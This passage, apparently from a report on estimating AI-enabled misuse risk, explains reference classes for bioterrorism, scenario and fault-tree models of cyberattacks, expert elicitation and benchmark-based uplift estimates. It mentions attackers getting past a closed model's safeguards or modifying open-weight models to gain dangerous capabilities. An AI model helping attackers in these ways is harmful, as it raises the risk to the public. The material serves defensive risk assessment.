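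Many failures also go unrecorded. About eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people who intend such an attack is more than 10 a year, over 30 times as many. Police may keep foiled plots secret, and would-be attackers who give up may never be noticed. If an analyst takes both N (attempts) and P (the success probability) from the same records, missing failures make N too low and P too high, and the errors cancel in the product. If P comes from laboratory tests or expert judgement instead, the estimated risk is too low by the same factor as N.

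### Reference classes and the record of biological terrorism

A reference class is a group of past events that an analyst considers similar enough to the event in question to use their frequency as an estimate. Biological terrorism is the natural class for an AI-enabled biological attack, but its size depends on the definition. The 33 attacks in *From pandemics to preparedness* amount to 0.7 a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, along with 24 "biocrimes" between 1990 and 2015. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* found 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. The highest rate is about six times the lowest, although all three counts cover roughly the same subject.

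The incidents were also far smaller than a catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* discusses many that were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. Of the 42 terrorist incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone, and the paper counts 17 infections and five deaths from them. It therefore assumes one incident a year with at most tens of deaths, which is of little use for estimating the risk of epidemics.

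Righetti instead looked for past attackers who might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to. He judged that there were about two such cases in 30 years among people with science or engineering degrees, and converted this to 0.01 attempts per million people per year. He also considered attempts to assassinate US presidents, which are also rare and extreme but better recorded. If epidemic terrorism were attempted as often, the rate would be about 0.1 per million, ten times higher. Righetti thought epidemic terrorism was probably much rarer than presidential assassination attempts but also suspected heavy under-reporting, so even the adjustments depend on judgement. More data on either type of attack wouldn't show which is the better comparison.

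The frequency of attacks also changes over time. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* identified 353 incidents, an average of almost seven a year. The number reached 32 in 2016 and fell to three to five a year by 2020–2021. The long-run average would have been far too low for 2016 and too high five years later. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves, shaped by political events and by attackers who copy one another.

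### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller attacks, as insurers do from smaller losses. Analysts often use a power law such as the Pareto curve, in which the rate of attacks with more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−a). The larger the exponent a, the faster the rate falls as x increases. If a = 1, attacks with more than 1,000 deaths are one-tenth as frequent as attacks with more than 100.

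Estimates based on the biological record depend heavily on the exponent. If the anthrax letters are counted as the only biological attack in 50 years to kill at least five people, the rate of such attacks is 2% a year. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths, which is 2,000 times that five-death threshold.

| Exponent a | Estimated interval between attacks with 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|
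| 0.5 | About 2,200 years |
| 1 | 100,000 years |
| 1.5 | About 4.5 million years |

These exponents are only illustrations, and one fatal attack is too little data to determine which is right. The extrapolation is so large that an error of just 0.1 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of two.

The approach is better supported for conventional terrorism, which has thousands of recorded attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's review cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008. Larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their attacks were no deadlier on average, and large events were as likely to come from small groups as from large ones. This makes it more reasonable to fit one distribution of attack sizes to all the groups.

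Extending such a curve to epidemics also assumes that the largest attacks cause harm in the same way as the small ones. With anthrax or ricin, how much of the agent the attacker makes and how well they spread it limit the number of victims. A contagious virus multiplies after release, so the number of deaths depends mainly on transmission and the public health response, and a curve fitted to poisonings contains no information about either.

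### The record describes a world before AI

All these methods use events from before AI systems could give substantial help with an attack, or from the first few years afterwards. They therefore bound only the baseline risk, not the marginal risk. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

Analysts could restrict the record to the AI period, but that period is very short. Counting from the start of 2023 gives about four years without a catastrophic attack. Under the exact version of the rule of three, the upper bound on the annual probability of such an attack is then 53%. Even this bound assumes that the systems of 2023 and 2026 pose the same risk.

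The relevance of the older record depends on why the attacks didn't happen. Righetti reports that the most common explanation is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If that is correct, the decades without attacks are a poor guide to a period in which AI makes them easier. If the main reason is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, the record remains more relevant. The absence of such epidemics is equally consistent with both explanations. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, such as chemical agents and anthrax, which is some evidence for the second. However, some of Righetti's sources suggested that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them.

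The baseline is still useful for checking a model. Suppose a model implies that epidemic attacks had a 20% annual probability even without AI. The chance of 50 years without one would then have been about 1 in 70,000, so the model is almost certainly wrong. The record can't be used in the same way to check the uplift the model adds for AI.

### How insurers price an invented attack

Insurers faced a similar shortage of data on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which caused about $45 billion in insured losses. According to a U.S. House committee report (2026), insurers recognised that they couldn't reliably model or price the risk, and many sharply raised their premiums or excluded terrorism from coverage. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the federal government shares very large losses with insurers.

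The US Treasury runs the programme and collects data from insurers every year. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) explains that there have been too few terrorism claims for insurers' usual methods to work, so since 2017 the Treasury has asked them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The scenario in the 2024 data call was a car bomb in central Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium-137 over parts of the city up to about 10 kilometres away. The Treasury specified the place, time and wind direction, and insurers calculated what they would owe for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers under their policies in force.

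The answers add up to about $10.1 billion. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, accounted for $5.8 billion, larger US insurers for $3.6 billion and certain foreign insurers for $0.7 billion. The total leaves out small insurers and legal liability claims, which made up about 12% of losses from the 2001 attacks.

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) adds two scenarios, including one in which most of the damage is digital.

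| Data call | Invented attack | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Attack in Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Radiological bomb in Atlanta | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Attack in Newark | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Combined physical and cyberattack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion, of which $12.9 billion is cyber losses |

Insurers can produce these figures without any comparable attack on record because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the affected area, and the Treasury tells them exactly what happens there. In the formula N × P × h, the exercise provides h, the harm, for one particular attack. It doesn't provide N or P, because insurers must assume that the attack has taken place. The Treasury doesn't need those numbers to see how insurers, reinsurers and the government would share the losses, which is the purpose of the exercise.

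A decision about catastrophic risk needs probabilities. If the Atlanta attack had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be about $100 million. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about $1 million, and the insurers' answers give no reason to prefer either figure. Premiums don't supply the probability either. Larger and small US insurers together earned about $3.3 billion from terrorism cover in 2023, but the Federal Insurance Office says that rates, at least for workers' compensation, would probably be higher without the government's share of the risk.

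Carpenter and colleagues adapt the Atlanta exercise to frontier AI and add probability estimates. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would cause.

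## How does a scenario model work?

A scenario model splits an attack into parts, gives each part a probability, and combines them. An underwriter has little evidence for directly estimating the yearly probability of an attack that nobody has ever carried out. The parts are easier to judge, such as how many people have the necessary skills, or how often a group with everything it needs still fails.

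A scenario model starts as a sequence of events without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as three steps: a hazard (an AI model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Estimating probabilities requires smaller steps, because no test or record shows how often a capable model leads to a release.

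In an invented example, ten groups a year try to build and release a destructive computer worm, but only 2% have the skills. Of the skilled groups, 25% can obtain the other means they need, mainly an unpatched flaw in widely used software. Of the groups with both, 20% complete the attack, and each completed attack causes $50 billion in damage.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event, here an attempt, and splits at each step into success and failure. With 10,000 attempts, the numbers at each split are:

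| Step | Attempts that get this far | Attempts that fail here | Attempts that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 |
| Means | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Execution | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Ten attempts in 10,000 succeed, or 0.1%. At ten attempts a year, that is one successful attack per century on average.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm to its possible causes. The damage from the worm is at the top. Skills, means and execution are below it, joined by an AND gate because the attack needs all three. "Means" has an OR gate below it, because a group could either buy a software flaw or find one itself. The analyst continues downwards until each branch ends in an event whose probability someone can estimate.

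*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows both methods from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers calculate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor core. The paper recommends working in both directions, since starting from known harms can reveal routes that an analyst missed when starting from the AI system's abilities.

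They also point out that engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts like these. A tree for misuse partly avoids this problem because its parts are the steps of an attack. But the analyst has no data on those steps comparable to the failure records for thousands of similar breakers.

### Multiplying along the chain

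The chain rule of probability gives the probability that every step succeeds:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". For the worm, the result is 2% × 25% × 20% = 0.1%. With ten attempts a year, the model gives an expected 0.01 successful attacks and $500 million in harm a year.

Each probability must apply to the attackers who have passed the earlier steps. The 25% in the example is the share of *skilled* groups that can obtain a flaw. Among all groups the share might be 5%, and an analyst who used that number would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

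Now suppose AI raises the share of skilled groups from 2% to 10%. The model gives 0.05 attacks and $2.5 billion a year. If the number of attempts also doubles, because more people think they could succeed, the result is 0.1 attacks and $5 billion.

These figures assume that the newly skilled groups do as well as the others at the later steps. Groups that gained their skills from a chatbot might be worse at handling unexpected problems. If only 5% of them completed the attack, compared with 20% of the original skilled groups, expected annual harm with ten attempts would be $1 billion instead of $2.5 billion. An analyst who changes one probability therefore has to check whether the later ones still hold.

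### Alternative routes

Where either of two routes is enough, the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

Suppose 1 in 10 skilled groups can buy a suitable flaw and 1 in 6 can find one. The formula gives 1/10 + 1/6 − 1/60 = 1/4, the 25% in the example. It subtracts the 1/60 of groups that can do both because adding the first two fractions counts them twice.

The formula is correct only if the two routes are independent. If every group that could buy a flaw could also find one, buying would add nothing to the total, which would be 1 in 6, or about 17%.

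With more than two independent routes, it is easier to calculate the probability that all of them fail and subtract it from one. For example, an AI system might give groups a third way to obtain a flaw, with a 20% chance of success. If the first two routes have a 75% chance of both failing, the probability that at least one of the three works is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 40%. A fault tree drawn before the system existed wouldn't include this route.

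The formula for independent routes overstates the chance of success when routes share a step. Suppose two routes both begin with a step that succeeds half the time, and each then has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each route has a 20% chance overall, so the formula gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. But both routes fail if the shared step fails, so the correct answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared step separately.

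### The same attack in a frequency model

In a frequency model, the worm takes one line:

10 attempts × 0.1% success × $50 billion = $500 million a year

This is the earlier product N × P × h, with 2% × 25% × 20% in place of P. The scenario model differs from the earlier model in where its numbers come from and in how easily an analyst can adjust them for AI.

An insurer would want to estimate the 0.1% success rate from records of past attempts, but at ten attempts a year, a single success would take a century on average. The scenario model needs more numbers, but each can come from a different source.

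| Number | Value | Possible evidence | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 a year | Police and intelligence files | More people think the attack is feasible |
| Skills | 2% | Trials of people working with and without AI | AI writes code and explains methods |
| Means | 25% | Prices and supply of software flaws | AI finds flaws |
| Execution | 20% | Past attacks that failed, tests on practice networks | AI corrects mistakes during the attack |
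| Damage | $50 billion | Losses from earlier worms, insurers' exercises | AI helps choose more damaging targets |

If a trial shows that AI makes five times as many people skilled enough, the analyst can change the 2% directly. Someone with only the overall 0.1% would have to build at least part of a scenario model to find out how much of it depended on skills.

Estimating each step separately is less useful for common crimes. If police reports already show that 2% of attempts at a certain type of fraud succeed, multiplying estimates for five separate steps may give a less accurate figure. The reports can still be used to check the model, since the product of the steps should be close to 2%.

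### Finding the bottleneck

Doubling any of the probabilities in the worm model doubles the result, but some can rise further than others. If every group had the skills, expected annual harm would increase 50-fold, to $25 billion. If every skilled group could obtain a flaw, it would increase only fourfold, to $2 billion, and certain success at the last step would increase it fivefold, to $2.5 billion. Skills are therefore the bottleneck. Help with the other steps would still raise expected harm, but most groups never reach those steps.

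Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar exercise to discover scenarios. They imagine one characteristic of an AI system, such as its knowledge of cybersecurity, at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, then ask what new harm becomes possible. Developers also look for bottlenecks without assigning probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends identifying the steps that most hinder attackers, so that developers can focus on stopping their models from helping with them.

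Google DeepMind measures bottlenecks by cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that once took so much time, money or expertise that only well-resourced attackers could manage them. Their method has four stages:

1. Choose typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks.
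2. Find the bottlenecks in each type of attack.
3. Design tests of how far an AI system reduces the cost of those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score.

For the second stage, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, including WannaCry and NotPetya. Rodriguez and colleagues defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. On average, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) accounted for 36% of the cost, reconnaissance for 19% and installation on the victim's systems for 3%. If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, the average attack would therefore cost about 18% less, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%.

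The paper reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024 solved 11 of 50 tasks, but it doesn't report how much money the model would save an attacker. That result is out of date, and even a current solve rate would be hard to convert into a cost, because solving 30% of malware tasks doesn't make malware 30% cheaper.

A lower cost may also affect the number of attempts more than each attempt's chance of success. A gang with $600,000 can afford two attacks at $300,000 each. If AI reduces the price to $200,000, the gang can afford three, even if each is no more likely to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with a budget of roughly $60 million suggests that money is not always the main obstacle. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities partly because an analyst using costs must convert time, money and knowledge into one unit. They regard the two approaches as complementary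 and take costs into account when estimating the number of attempts.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method that connects AI test results to a scenario model. Murray and colleagues divide it into six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible, reflects past attacks and covers the main ways AI could help.
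2. **Break each scenario into numbers.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step and the damage per successful attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Past rates and case studies provide values for attackers with little or no help from AI, and a specialist reviews them.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are cheaper to repeat for each new system than trials with human participants.
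5. **Estimate the uplift.** A panel of specialists judges what each number would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation draws values for all the numbers at random, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

The second step splits the attempt rate into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can affect the two differently. It might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, or it might let existing attackers work faster. If 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, N is 500. If there were twice as many gangs and each made twice as many attempts, N would be 2,000.

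In the fifth step, the panel considers about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them to produce a curve. Suppose the panel thinks a gang would have a 30% chance of writing working malware with an AI system that could solve the second task, and 50% with one that could solve the fourth. For a new system that can solve the third task but nothing harder, the analysts might read 40% off the curve without reconvening the panel.

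This works only if the benchmark measures a skill the step requires. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and reports separate results for each. Its two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair real software flaws. Some of the attacks depend on social engineering (tricking people into granting access), which neither benchmark tests. The panel had to infer that ability from performance on technical tasks, a limitation that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

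The analysts must also decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to match with benchmarks and show more clearly where a defence would help. But a detailed list of steps would omit some methods that a specialist could consider if asked a broader question, such as whether a state's hackers could get into a network. Specialists may also imagine different methods when they estimate each narrow step, so that the combined result describes an attack that could not happen. Errors can also accumulate as the number of steps grows.

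For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they treat each as either succeeding or failing. They also try to avoid counting a failure twice. If attackers have to finish their reconnaissance before an attack can begin, they set its chance of success to 100% and use a lower number of attempts. Similarly, if an analyst takes the worm model's attempt rate from police files that list only skilled groups, they shouldn't also multiply it by the 2%.

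### How the network combines the steps

SaferAI arranges the numbers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an event or quantity and arrows show which nodes influence others. The network contains AND and OR gates like those in a fault tree, plus a CHOICE gate for attackers who can try only one of several routes. For instance, a spy could send stolen data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it on a USB stick, but trying both might expose the operation.

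The choice of gate can change the result considerably. In the worm case, an OR gate between buying and finding a flaw gave 25%. If each group could try only one route, and half chose each, the probability would be the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 6, or about 13%.

A network can also represent a cause that affects several steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time. The rest are novices who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% at each step, so treating the steps as independent gives 25% for the whole attack. But experts complete both steps 81% of the time and novices 1%, so the overall rate is 41%. The chain rule gives the same answer. Most attackers who pass the first step are experts, so the probability of passing the second step after the first is 82%, and 50% times 82% is 41%. Adding the attacker's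 skill as a node that influences both steps lets the network represent this dependence between them.

Murray and colleagues leave out some connections to keep the work manageable. Their gates assume that an attack can't succeed by a route missing from the diagram. They also don't link the probability of success to the number of attackers, although they expect more people to try when success becomes more likely. In the worm case, a model without this link would give $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion unless the analyst doubled the number of attempts separately.

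The simulation's range of results reflects only the specialists' uncertainty about average values. It leaves out the variation between ordinary attacks and extremely damaging ones. Murray and colleagues warn that this omission probably makes the simulation underestimate total risk where very large losses are possible, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

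For unprecedented events, Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities falsely precise. They give this simplified example of how to break down a scenario:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

This is the chain rule again, but the first term concerns the AI system's capability, whereas the 2% in the worm case described the attackers. Once tests have shown that a system has the capability, the first term is close to one and nearly all the uncertainty is in the other two. The second term alone covers how many people want to misuse the system, whether they can get access to it and how often they try. That is too much for one estimate, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to divide complicated scenarios further.

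Assessors then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each of the 54 combinations into a risk level between 0 and 9.

Two assessors who can't agree on whether a probability is 0.3% or 0.5% may still agree on a band. However, a band can be so wide that a risk stays in it even after a fivefold increase like the one AI caused in the worm case, so bands are more useful for ranking very different risks than for measuring marginal risk.

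The headline result is the highest risk level among all the scenarios, so ten scenarios at level 6 produce the same headline result as one. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because averaging can hide the worst risks. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity. Neither output gives an expected annual harm that can be compared with the one from a frequency model.

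### Who can use the AI system

The worm model already includes access to a software flaw. It also needs a term for access to the AI system, because raising the skilled share from 2% to 10% assumed that every group could use the system. Murray and colleagues similarly assume in their cyber models that attackers have complete access to a system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This assumption is reasonable for open-weight models but overstates the risk from a system that few attackers can use.

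Access can enter the formula as q, the share of attackers who get the AI system's full help:

expected annual harm = N × [q × P₁ + (1 − q) × P₀] × h

P₁ is the probability of success with the system, and P₀ is the probability without it. In the worm case, P₁ is 0.5% and P₀ is 0.1%. The next table keeps the number of attempts at ten a year and uses invented values of q for three ways of releasing the system.

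| Release | Share of attackers with full help (q) | Expected annual harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 100% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Public service with safeguards | 30% | $1.1 billion | $600 million |
| Vetted users only | 2% | $540 million | $40 million |

Estimating q is difficult. Developers can pay specialists to attack their safeguards, but the specialists' success rate depends on their skill and the time they spend, and real attackers differ in both. The attackers who get past safeguards may also be the ones who already have the skills to write a worm. In that case, they would gain less from the system than the formula assumes, and the marginal risk would be lower.

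The value of q can also change after release. If someone steals the weights of a system meant for vetted users and publishes them, q could rise from 2% to nearly 100%. A developer that publishes the weights can't lower q afterwards, because people can keep the copies they have downloaded.

The marginal risk also depends on what else attackers can use. Suppose a weaker open-weight model already gives every group a 0.3% chance of success. Expected annual harm is then $1.5 billion before the new system appears. Releasing the new system to vetted users adds $20 million, offering it to the public with safeguards adds $300 million, and releasing its weights adds $1 billion. Attackers do fall back on weaker models, as the hacker whom Acronis traced did.

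## How do experts supply the missing numbers?

The worm model in the previous section used invented numbers. In a real estimate, someone has to judge whether 0.5%, 2% or 10% of groups have the skills to write the worm, with no records to count them from. Analysts therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. They can ask about each step of an attack and multiply the answers, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, or ask directly for the probability of the catastrophe.

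### Two private rounds with a discussion in between

In an ordinary meeting, the first number that someone mentions tends to pull the others towards it, and people may defer to whoever is most senior. A Delphi study avoids some of this by collecting estimates privately over several rounds and letting participants compare their answers between rounds. Murray and colleagues used a version called the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

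1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the two limits. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts meet to compare estimates and reasons. In this case superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, ran the meeting online.
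3. Each expert privately gives the same four numbers again, changed or unchanged.
4. The analysts combine the second-round answers.

Suppose two experts both give a best guess that 2% of groups could write a worm, with a range of 1% to 6%. One is 90% confident that the true share is in that range, and the other is only 50% confident. The second expert thinks the true share is just as likely to be outside the range as inside it, so the analysts have to fit a much wider distribution to that answer. The protocol lets experts state their own confidence because its designers think this reduces the biases that make people misjudge how sure they are.

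The discussion can reveal that the experts understood the question differently. If one expert counted groups that would buy ready-made code and another didn't, the gap between their first estimates has little to do with AI. Differences that remain in the second round are more likely to be real disagreements about attackers or technology.

### Combining the answers

Analysts can't simply average the best guesses. People asked for a best guess tend to give the value they think most likely, which can be far from the mean when the distribution is lopsided. Murray and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use the PERT distribution, a related curve with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

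(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks 100 gangs is the most likely number and the fitted curve runs from 50 to 750, the mean is 200. Expected annual harm depends on the mean, so using the most likely number instead would give half the harm this expert's answers imply.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every number in the model from that expert's curves, which keeps each expert's answers together. If the experts who expect more attacks also expect a larger share of them to succeed, averaging the two numbers separately and then multiplying them would understate the harm. Multiplying yearly averages had the same effect when the larger losses came in the years with more losses.

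Every expert has the same chance of being picked, so someone with poor judgement counts as much as someone with a good record. To weight them differently, the analysts would need the same people's earlier forecasts on similar questions whose answers are now known.

### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel worked on one of the nine attack models, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. The experts had to estimate ten numbers at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses per round, with limits, confidence and reasons for each. The process takes weeks or months. To reduce the work, the analysts didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

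The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Quantities may vary more partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. If two experts put the success rate of one step at 40% and 80%, their risk estimates differ by a factor of two, but if they expect 100 and 1,000 gangs, their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Better tests of AI systems would mostly reduce the disagreement about probabilities.

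The panel's answers also give some information about how well experts judge their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range, unless they know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues measured how strongly the width of each expert's ranges correlated with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group. The actual values ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. This measures consistency, so a panel could do well on it even if its members were all wrong in the same way.

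Some experts also made more obvious mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. The panel had nine people, so each expert supplies 11% of the simulation's draws.

### From a test score to a probability

The experts had to connect results on a benchmark with the steps of an attack. For each step they estimated

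P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

This is the chain rule's probability for step i, with B standing for the hardest benchmark task the AI system can solve.

Suppose an attack has three steps with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 40% without AI, which gives an overall probability of 6%. If a system that can solve a certain task raises them to 45%, 60% and 50%, the overall probability more than doubles to 13.5%, although no single step rose by more than half. Errors compound in the same way. If a panel overestimated each of five steps by a fifth, its overall estimate would be about 2.5 times too high.

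Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on a language model to mark the answers. They generally used Cybench for steps involving cryptography or the inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps involving breaking into working systems.

The mapping requires ranking the tasks by difficulty, and that ranking is uncertain. Murray and colleagues rank Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took, but a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so they had language models rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and had a cybersecurity expert check part of the result. They must also convert a system's score into the single hardest task it can solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved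 55% of Cybench, but a system can solve some hard tasks and fail easier ones, so no single point on the difficulty scale fully describes its ability.

The choice of benchmark also affects the experts' estimates of uplift, which rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or only because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

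The mapping from benchmark scores is weakest for estimates of how many gangs will attack, how often, and how much damage they will do. The risk models base these estimates on the same two benchmarks they use for the steps of an attack, but a benchmark score has little bearing on them, and the panel disagreed most about these numbers. Experts have a fairly short inference to make for a single step, because exploiting a real software flaw in a test is close to what an attacker does at one step of a real attack.

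Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to replace part of this judgement with measurement. They define an uplift ratio U, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and suggest fitting an equation of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on a benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changes with that score. After fitting the equation to past trials with human participants, researchers could estimate a new system's uplift from its benchmark scores. They could then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was worrying.

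Too few trials exist to fit such an equation well, and Vaccaro and colleagues criticise many of them for small samples or missing control groups. Results can also conflict within one field. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little bioscience training performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they had language models. In the laboratory trial with 153 participants, 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, so U was about 0.8. An equation fitted to the computer-based tasks would have badly overpredicted the laboratory result.

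An increase in the success rate from 1% to 5% and an increase from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of U = 5, but the second produces 15 times as many additional successes. A scenario model therefore needs both success rates.

### Language models as simulated experts

A full set of nine attack models needs thousands of estimates, more than a panel of volunteers can provide, so Murray and colleagues tried simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and told it to answer as each one. They prompted it to go through the steps of the benchmark task, the baseline figures and the reasons for uncertainty before giving an estimate. They used only one round because a second made little difference to the quality of the answers. A human expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones.

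On the ransomware model, where the human panel's answers were available, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans' and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The model multiplies the quantities together, so these gaps compound. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the humans', the estimated harm would be an eighth of the humans' figure. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

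Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may underestimate total risk. The comparison can't settle this, because nobody knows whether the nine humans were right. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since one would expect agreement from a single language model answering under five descriptions. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. The human panel covered only one of the nine models, so the uplift estimates in the other eight depend on the simulated experts.

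### A direct question about epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk as a whole. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

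Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about what language models could do and then under 13 hypothetical ones. One assumption was that, in the first quarter of 2026, AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert gave 0.3% without any assumption and 1.5% with this one. Several other assumptions led to similar increases. Taken at face value, the change from 0.3% to 1.5% raises expected deaths from at least 300 to at least 1,500 a year.

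The 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 that covers both the case where AI has reached that level and the case where it hasn't, so it isn't quite a baseline risk. Suppose a forecaster gives the two median answers and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists. For the answers to be consistent, the risk without the capability must be about 0.17%, because 10% × 1.5% + 90% × 0.17% = 0.3%. The capability would then be associated with a ninefold increase in risk instead of a fivefold one. Some of that increase might come from other things that are likely if AI advances so quickly, so the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of troubleshooting advice.

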